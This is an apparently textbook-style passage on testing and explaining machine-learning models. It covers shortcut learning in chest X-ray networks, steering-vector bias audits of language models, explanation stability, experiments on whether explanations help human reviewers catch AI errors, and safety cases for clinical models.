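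Changing one medical finding without affecting another is much harder than erasing a tag. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add findings to normal chest X-rays. Adding a lung mass raised several networks' predictions for unrelated conditions, which suggests that they treat signs of one illness as evidence of others. However, a radiologist and a radiology resident who reviewed 800 edited images often saw an enlarged heart that had not been requested. For most of the requested findings, it appeared in 35% to 50% of the images. If a network's prediction of an enlarged heart rises after such an edit, the network may therefore be correctly detecting a change in the image.

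*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) recommends auditing a classifier with a close variant of the original image that the classifier assigns to the other class, and argues that this may be more useful than the most realistic image. Such a variant can show what the classifier responds to, but the tester still has to judge whether anything like it would ever occur in a hospital.

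Cooke and colleagues also tried to fix the unwanted effects by training a new network on both real and edited X-rays. When they repeated their test, most of the effects had disappeared. However, the new network tended to underestimate a finding when another was present, probably because each edited training image had only one added finding. Passing a test is weaker evidence when the developers have trained on the same kind of edit the test uses, so it helps that accuracy also improved on outside data for five of the six conditions.

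Testers can reuse a check for a known shortcut on new datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of these networks can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others in a dataset, a diagnostic network could learn the same shortcut. The checks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

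### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, published by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee in 2021, applies most of this procedure to networks meant to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many research groups reported such networks early in the pandemic, but they usually published training instructions instead of the networks themselves, so DeGrave and colleagues built their own versions. They audited hundreds of these versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

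They built one of their two datasets in the usual way, with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and more than 112,000 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between these sources could therefore predict the diagnosis. For the other dataset, they took both positive and negative X-rays from the region around Valencia in Spain.

The networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative images they were trained on came from the same region.

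A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts. For example, X-rays in journals may show more obvious disease than those of patients identified by a laboratory test. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, as it did when they used simpler models, so shortcuts were the most likely explanation.

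They then looked for the shortcuts with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of COVID-19 would be. They also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows from the journal figures, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. To find other possible shortcuts, the researchers trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs but also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 detectors usually put the transformed images in the opposite class.

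Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can highlight a tag that a network doesn't use, so the researchers checked the suspected features by editing images. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's output more.

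They tested the patient's position in the same way. In positive images, the shoulders tended to be at the top edge. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners multiplied the predicted odds by about 700, again a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that the markers and the position of the shoulders can have a very large effect, but not how often this happens.

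The study's warning about tests at outside hospitals rests on possible shortcuts present in both datasets. Differences in patient position were similar in the two, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. The conclusion that shortcuts account for most of the networks' performance is less certain. Half of that performance disappeared on outside data, but DeGrave and colleagues didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts that work in both places.

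### Changing a concept inside a language model

A tester can erase a tag, but it is much harder to erase gender from a loan application, because a name, a job or a turn of phrase may hint at it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the concept in the model's activations instead of the text. They collect texts with masculine and feminine associations and calculate a direction v that separates them in the activations at one layer. Then they give the model an application that doesn't state the applicant's gender, and change its activation h at that layer:

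h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ is the amount of gender signal already present, measured from a neutral reference point. Subtracting ρv̂ removes that signal, and adding λv puts in a chosen amount, from masculine at λ = −1 to feminine at λ = 1. The rest of the model then runs as usual. The researchers repeat this, changing λ in steps of 0.2, and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender, which should be close to zero if gender is irrelevant to the decision. The method builds on TCAV, but the slope also measures how strongly the concept affects the output.

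Cyberey and colleagues tested open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four simulated tasks: assessing credit, deciding court cases, admitting students and answering medical questions. In the credit task, each model estimated the probability that an applicant was a bad risk. The table gives the probability for women minus the probability for men, in percentage points, so a negative number means that men got worse ratings.

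| Model | Gender stated in the text | Gender suggested by a name | Gender changed in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

An auditor who only changed the stated gender would have found almost no bias in Llama. Changing the activations suggested a much larger effect. To check whether that effect was real, the researchers replaced the stated gender with first names from US birth records. With names given almost exclusively to girls or boys, the gap in Llama's ratings approached the result from changing the activations. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, both the name test and the activation test indicated bias in the opposite direction from the stated-gender test.

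The last column is a slope, so its size isn't strictly comparable with a difference between two groups. The result for Qwen shows that the internal method doesn't always find more bias. In the admissions and medical tasks, both methods mostly found differences below one point, which is some evidence that the internal method doesn't find bias everywhere.

Changing activations might also disturb other information that the model needs. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the credit ratings came from other factors, such as credit history. For the most important factors, changing the activations shifted this share by at most 0.01, while adding names shifted it by up to 0.07.

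The court results are less secure. Saul-7B, a legal model, had to convict or acquit a defendant based on a single statement. Its conviction rate was 2.9 points higher for statements in African American English than for equivalent statements in mainstream English, while the internal test gave a racial sensitivity of 19.7. When the researchers calculated the direction from a different set of texts, that sensitivity fell to 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the conviction rate was 14.7 points lower for Black defendants. Cyberey and colleagues see this conflict as evidence that tests on inputs are unreliable. But the model may respond differently to a stated race than to a dialect, in which case an auditor needs to report both results.

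The method also assumes that a single direction in the activations can represent the concept, and it doesn't identify which words in a real application trigger the bias. The name test did connect the bias to real inputs, and it needed only black-box access. The internal test showed that the result for stated gender was incomplete.

### When the explanation itself is unstable

Testers can also check whether an explanation changes when the input barely does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this by searching near an input x for the point x′ that changes the explanation most relative to the change in the input:

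L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here e(x) is the list of scores that the explanation gives for x. A high value of L means very similar inputs can get very different explanations, but there is no universal threshold for an acceptable L. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods and found that most were unstable, with LIME among the worst. In one case, a slight change to a photograph of a dog lowered the network's probability for the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the gradient heat map dramatically.

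They also question their own criterion, because an explanation perhaps shouldn't be stable if the model isn't. For example, suppose a version of the lesion-or-tag model outputs the strength of the lesion or the strength of the tag, whichever is larger. With a lesion of 0.51 and a tag of 0.50, the gradient is 1 for the lesion and 0 for the tag. Swapping the two strengths also swaps the gradients, while the output stays at 0.51. L is at least 100 here, yet both explanations are correct, because the model has switched from one feature to the other.

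If a model's output is unstable, its SHAP scores must be somewhat unstable too. Günther and colleagues point out that the scores add up to the output minus a fixed average, so the output can't jump unless at least one score changes. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) found a related result, that smooth models tend to have more stable explanations. But a stable output can still have an unstable explanation, as in the dog photograph and the lesion-or-tag example.

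Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right standard depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for faults should want to see the noisy pixels a network uses, even if they differ from image to image. Someone trying to learn about the disease needs the features that matter consistently. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's activations or output. An explanation that changes because the network's internal processing has changed gets a better score than one that changes for no apparent reason.

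Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that instability is inevitable when a simpler model is used to approximate a complex one. Like Afroogh and colleagues' argument, this applies to LIME but not to gradients. Leonelli's stronger argument is that institutions such as courts and benefits offices have to give consistent reasons in similar cases, and an explanation that varies from case to case doesn't help them do that, even if it is faithful.

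Stability scores also depend on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared the heat maps of three chest X-ray networks before and after a final stage of training. With a method called LayerCAM, the highlighted areas overlapped most for the InceptionV3 network, at 0.777 compared with 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 had the higher overlap, at 0.690 compared with 0.643. A developer could therefore make either network look more stable by choosing which method to report.

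Retraining also causes problems when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be simultaneously faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next and free of ties. It reports that the most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. A permanent test that requires the lesion to stay at the top of the ranking could therefore fail after harmless retraining. A test that pastes a tag onto images of healthy knees and measures the change in the output avoids this problem.

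## Whether explanations help human reviewers

A network that has passed its tests can still be wrong about a patient, and a hospital may rely on a doctor to catch the error. In several large experiments, showing people explanations did little to help them catch errors, and sometimes made them worse at it.

### What a reviewer has to do

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a cycle of monitoring a system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. In one of their examples, an AI tool flags possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist watches for false alarms and missed cases, judges whether an error endangers the patient, decides whether to override the tool, and changes the report.

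Monitoring only works if the right information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs authority, skill, willingness and an action that is still possible in the time left. An explanation could help with monitoring by supplying information or drawing attention to it. But it can't give a junior doctor the authority to overrule an AI tool, and reading it leaves the doctor less time to look at the scan.

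Many oversight arrangements fail in ways that an explanation can't fix. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that each of two official overseers would leave responsibility to the other.

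A reviewer can accept a wrong output, which is over-reliance, or reject a correct one. For a yes-or-no question, the accuracy of the reviewer and the AI together is

accuracy = a · h + (1 − a) · (1 − o)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, h is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer accepts, and o is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. Suppose the knee network is right 84% of the time, and a doctor accepts 92% of its correct outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. Their combined accuracy is 88.5%. If heat maps make the doctor more trusting, and these shares rise to 95% and 40%, combined accuracy rises to 89.4%, even though the doctor now misses a third more network errors. Higher combined accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has improved oversight.

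### Seeing how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more errors when they can see exactly how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, which in the New York version added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but within each experiment its predictions were almost always the same for every group.

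People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers also included apartments with odd layouts, such as a one-bedroom with three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added a lot for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

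The formula describes the model exactly, so an unfaithful explanation can't be the reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. In their third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The fourth experiment dropped that step and the difference returned, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The participants were laypeople who received a flat fee, so they had little financial reason to answer carefully.

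Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of individual outputs. They noticed that in earlier studies the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by leading people to defer to the AI. They therefore chose examples on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, book reviews or questions from a law-school admission test, and paid bonuses for accuracy. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase chosen by an expert. For the law-school questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

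On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score were 89% accurate, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people without help. People who also saw LIME highlights for the AI's answer were 88% accurate. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores alone in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

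Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5%, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes and learned to trust it less. Bansal and colleagues also showed people evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

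### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical staff might use explanations better, because they know which parts of an X-ray should matter. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a 2023 trial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The clinicians diagnosed real cases of respiratory failure with help from an AI model that rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

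According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians' diagnoses were right about 73% of the time without help from an AI model. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 4.4 percentage points with explanatory heat maps and 2.9 points without them. The researchers also showed the clinicians deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely for any patient aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Their heat maps highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as bone density, but seeing these didn't help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

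A heat map should be most useful in a case like this, where the fault was visible and the clinicians had the training to recognise it. The result is also worse than the one for the faulty dog-breed classifier, where seeing an explanation at least made people somewhat more cautious. The small benefit of heat maps with the accurate model is weak evidence that they helped clinicians judge its advice, because clinicians who simply accepted more of that advice would also have done better.

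Other medical results are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The gain from adding the heat map wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactuals to LIME and another attribution method on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction. Bansal and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of better decisions.

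### A hundred experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that tasks with different scales can be compared.

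People with AI help did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight of individual outputs becomes less reliable as the AI becomes better at the task than its reviewers.

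There are reasons to have a reviewer besides average accuracy. A hospital may accept a few more minor errors to catch a dangerous one, and in some fields the law or ethics rules out full automation. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in such cases the relevant comparison is with people alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no significant difference to the results. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. However, their comparison groups all kinds of explanation together. If a few kinds help and most don't, the average could easily hide the benefit.

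### When people can check the answer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations can reduce overreliance. They argue that people accept wrong outputs because checking takes too much effort for what they gain from it. In earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had no reason to use it.

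In a simple version of this argument, a check always reveals an error and leads to the right answer. A reviewer then has a reason to check an explanation only if

cost of checking < cost of doing the task alone, and

cost of checking < (1 − a) · B

where a is the AI's accuracy and B is what the reviewer gains from a right answer instead of a wrong one. If B is £1 and the AI is 80% accurate, a check is worth at most 20p of effort. If the AI is 99% accurate, it is worth 1p. Good performance therefore gives reviewers less reason to look, unless an error would cost them a great deal.

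Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), which take a long time to solve but not to check, it reduced over-reliance. Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use, such as a highlighted route instead of a list of written directions. It also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

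These explanations were ideal because every error was visible in them, which is rarely true of real explanations. For example, a heat map for a wrong diagnosis can look exactly like one for a correct diagnosis.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this. People and the AI together did better than either alone in all five cases where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also did better than either alone, so the explanations may have added nothing.

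The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes also involved tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, which may differ from loan decisions or medical diagnosis in ways other than whether explanations allow verification.

The account fits most of the negative results. A highlighted word in a beer review doesn't settle whether the review is positive, so a careful reader still has to read the rest. Checking an argument for an answer to a law-school question takes about as much thought as answering the question. A heat map over the lungs doesn't show whether a diagnosis of pneumonia is correct.

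It fits the apartment experiments less well. It correctly predicts that the formula wouldn't help, but not that the formula would make people worse at correcting errors. Anyone who multiplied $350,000 by three bathrooms could see from the formula why the price was too high. But people corrected the price properly only after a warning about the layout, so reviewers can need a prompt to check for an error even when they have the information to find it.

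Fok and Weld suggest that, at best, an explanation of the AI's process shows that the AI is doing something unexpected, so the person can disregard its advice. The clinicians who used the biased medical models had explanations of this kind and still did badly. A doctor who distrusts a heat map has to make the diagnosis unaided, with the AI's suggestion already in mind.

An explanation can also let a reviewer verify one answer but not its opposite. In a maze, a legal route proves that an exit is reachable, but an illegal route doesn't prove that no legal one exists. Similarly, an AI that reports a fracture can mark the spot for a radiologist to check, but a normal X-ray has no spot to mark, so the radiologist has to search the whole image. Explanations therefore help reviewers catch false alarms more than missed diagnoses.

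Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to these decisions, because if a person can confirm the answer from the evidence, it doesn't matter whether the AI used the same evidence. They point out that this applies only to decisions about individual cases. An engineer looking for a spurious signal, such as the hospital tag, still needs to know what the network uses.

### Language models and agents

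A language model can explain its answer in sentences, and a doctor can check each one against the scan. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases each, with scans and a short description. The radiologists worked alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or written reasoning that led to a diagnosis.

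| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnosis followed, when its explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% for the first |
| Written reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

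Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. Accuracy rose substantially with written reasoning, and by 7.2 points more than with a diagnosis that had little or no explanation. But the last column doesn't support their conclusion about the cause, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with written reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also somewhat more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so some of the radiologists' gain may have come from better advice.

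The researchers tried to separate these effects. Written reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. That advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, though they note that this excludes the cases in which the model's help made the most difference. The trial is good evidence that the format of an explanation matters and that a ranked list can encourage over-reliance, but weaker evidence that written reasoning helps doctors catch errors.

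Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to review because the final result may not show what went wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only what its programs displayed. The agent never completed a full task. Many different faults in a program can produce the same visible result, so the people couldn't tell the agent which one to fix. Reviewers would have more evidence if they could see the code and the agent's intermediate results, but they would also have to read far more.

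Some teams therefore have people review the work at several stages. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a system for AI-assisted social science that stops at checkpoints for human review. The checkpoints sharply reduced critical failures in finished papers, such as analyses that the data couldn't support. The benefit was largest on a historical dataset that published research rarely covers, where the AI was probably at its weakest. This agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people add most when they are better than the AI. Even with the checkpoints, a substantial share of the studies lacked a credible basis for their causal claims.

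Review also takes a lot of time. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners about AI-written code. One estimated that reviewing code takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". The practitioners didn't want to remove human review, but some had stopped trying to understand every line. They wrote more detailed specifications beforehand, used automatic checks to reject code that broke known rules, and kept human attention for design decisions that no rule could capture. Five interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show how an explanation can lose its value when reviewers don't have time to read it.

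### Checkable evidence, planted errors and workload

To help reviewers, designers should start with evidence that reviewers can check quickly. For the knee network, this could be an X-ray with the edges of the two bones marked and the gap between them given in millimetres. A doctor can see at a glance whether the lines are in the right place, but a heat map centred on the joint doesn't allow that check. For a language model that answers questions about documents, the evidence could be the passage that contains the answer. The expert verification that Afroogh and colleagues propose applies the same idea to a whole system.

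The third apartment experiment is a reason to ask for a reviewer's own judgement before showing the AI's, and the fourth is a reason to flag unusual cases. But such measures can also lead reviewers to reject correct outputs. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that forced people to think before they relied on the AI, for example by making them wait for its explanation. People accepted fewer wrong outputs but also fewer correct ones, and ended up no more accurate than people without an AI.

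Hospitals can test whether explanations help reviewers by mixing cases with known wrong outputs into the review queue, then comparing how many of the same errors reviewers catch with and without explanations. They can remove the planted errors before they affect a patient. The queue also needs correct outputs with known answers, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Even if a reviewer catches all 30 planted errors in a small test, their true miss rate for similar errors could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

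Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of research proposals by giving them pairs that differed by one planted flaw. Leading models missed many of the flaws and favoured specific, conventional and transparent procedures even when those features contained the flaw. The paper describes its accuracy figures as optimistic, because a real proposal may have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version to compare it with. A hospital that plants only obvious errors would likewise overestimate how well its doctors catch real ones.

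These results are also a reason to test another model as a reviewer before using it to reduce the human workload. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that showing model reviewers a record of the steps behind a decision shifted the threshold they used to judge it. The evidence against each faulty decision was easy to see, so the experiment couldn't establish whether such a record would help hide a less obvious error.

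Reviewers' workload therefore needs a limit from the start. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting outputs quickly. A system's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

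A team can use such figures to decide how much AI output to allow. If review takes three to four times as long as generation, an agent that writes code for two hours creates six to eight hours of review, about a full working day for one person. Adding a second agent would require a second reviewer or automatic checks that halve the review work. If the first reviewer had to work twice as fast instead, they would still sign off on every change but would not have enough time to find the errors.

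## Explanations in safety cases, standards and law

A hospital deciding whether to use the knee network may have test results, explanations and a record of how often its doctors catch the network's errors. It needs a way to weigh these together. Engineers in industries such as railways and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

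### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "the knee network is safe to use as a second opinion at this hospital", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, describes the argument as the reasoning that links a claim to its evidence. In one of its examples, the claim is that a system is robust, the argument is that the developers trained it on adversarial examples, and the evidence is a record of that training.

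The argument in this example is too weak for its claim, because a network can still fail on new adversarial examples after such training. The claim also needs test results. Writing out the argument makes gaps like this easier to find. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim a "defeater".

Part of a safety case for the knee network might look like this:

| Claim | Direct evidence | What an explanation can add |
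|---|---|---|
| The network is accurate for this hospital's patients | Error rates on the hospital's own X-rays | Very little |
| The hospital tag does not affect the output | Outputs with the tag pasted on and erased | A reason to test the tag in the first place |
| The network responds to signs of arthritis | Outputs after edits to the joint space and bone spurs | A ranking of features for doctors to judge |
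| Doctors catch the network's serious errors | Results for errors planted in the review queue | Marks on the image that a doctor can check |

Explanations are a good source of defeaters, such as a heat map that highlights the tag. They can also support a narrow positive claim, for example that the network uses the width of the joint space, but they give little support to the claim that it uses no spurious signal.

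### Weaning patients from a ventilator

Jia and colleagues built part of a safety case for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long means more discomfort for the patient and a continued risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement was therefore that the prediction be timely.

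Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model on a public collection of intensive-care records. A convolutional neural network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree, both of which people can often read directly. They would prefer a readable model if it performed about as well, but they chose the network and explained it with post-hoc methods. The gap may be partly due to how they trained the alternatives. A random forest combines many decision trees and usually beats a single tree, but theirs had an AUC of only 0.748.

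Jia and colleagues had to decide whether to train their network on patients who had needed a breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. Doctors may have removed the tube too early in these cases, and the network could learn to repeat the mistake. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without. Overall accuracy differed only slightly, so they picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. This patient still needed the ventilator, but the network trained on the failed cases predicted that the patient did not.

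Jia and colleagues then used influence functions to estimate how each training example had affected that prediction. Three of the failed cases were among the 15 most harmful examples. More of the failed cases with a large influence had worsened the prediction than improved it, so they left these patients out of the training data. The explanation was useful here because accuracy alone didn't settle whether to include them. But a single patient is weak evidence for a decision about a whole group, and the researchers might have reached the opposite decision if they had examined a patient on whom the other network was right.

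They used DeepLIFT to check that the finished network relied on sound medical factors. This feature-attribution method compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a baseline input, which here gave every feature its lowest value in the data. On average, the most important feature was the patient's level of sedation or agitation, followed by the oxygen concentration, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. The ranking matched clinicians' expectations and published evidence on weaning, which makes it plausible but doesn't establish that it is faithful to how the network works. An average can also hide a small group of patients for whom the network relies on something else.

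Finally, they tested robustness with counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman. The network gave her a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The program DiCE found three altered versions of her record that brought the score below 0.5 without changing features such as her age and gender. Each version changed at least five features, and all three lowered one pressure setting from 10 to 5 and added a successful test of her own breathing.

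Jia and colleagues treat the need for five changes as a sign that the network is robust for this patient, and note that they would have to examine many more patients. But the search may have missed a smaller set of changes that would also flip the output. Counting changes can also make a network look more robust when it ignores important information. If this network ignored the breathing test, it would be worse at its task, but flipping its output might take more changes.

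The safety argument combines these results with other evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None presented | Open |
| The choice of model balances performance and explainability | Comparison of six models | Supported |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly supported |
| The software is correctly built | None presented | Open |
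| The network performs well | AUC | Supported |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly supported |
| The network relies on valid medical factors | DeepLIFT, published evidence and clinicians' review | Supported |

Even some of the supported claims omit important information. The network's AUC of 0.923 is higher than those of the alternatives, but a hospital can't determine from it how often the network would recommend removing a tube too early.

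Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety on their own. Post-hoc explanations are inexact and don't justify a model's behaviour, and researchers lack agreed measures for choosing between methods. Jia and colleagues would add established software checks, mathematical verification and often clinical trials, and would generate new explanations whenever the model changes.

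### Choosing an explanation for a purpose

Developers who use an explanation in a safety case also have to argue that it suits its purpose. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument for this. Under this pattern, developers have to show that the method gives the right kind of information and is faithful enough to the model. They also have to show that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time, in the right setting and in a format those people can understand.

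These requirements depend on how the system is used. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident. If engineers can produce heat maps but doctors never see them, the heat maps can't support a claim about the doctors' decisions.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a tissue map, and another makes a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians reach a diagnosis in a similar order, so they can follow the system's overall logic. Ward and Habli consider the map a faithful explanation by definition, because it is a step in the system's calculation.

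This is a strong argument for the system as a whole, but it doesn't explain what happens inside either network. A doctor could notice an error in the map by comparing it with the scan, but that comparison wouldn't reveal whether the second network had relied on a spurious pattern in a correct map.

### How much several checks catch together

A safety case often relies on several checks, and their combined value depends on whether they miss the same faults. In general, the share of faults that gets past all three of the checks discussed so far is

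P(tests miss) × P(explanations miss, if tests missed) × P(reviewers miss, if both missed)

Suppose, for illustration, that tests miss 20% of faults, explanations miss 50% and reviewers miss 40%. If the checks are independent, out of 100 faults the tests miss 20, the explanations miss 10 of those, and the reviewers miss 4 of those 10. But if the explanations and reviewers miss the same 20 faults as the tests, all 20 remain.

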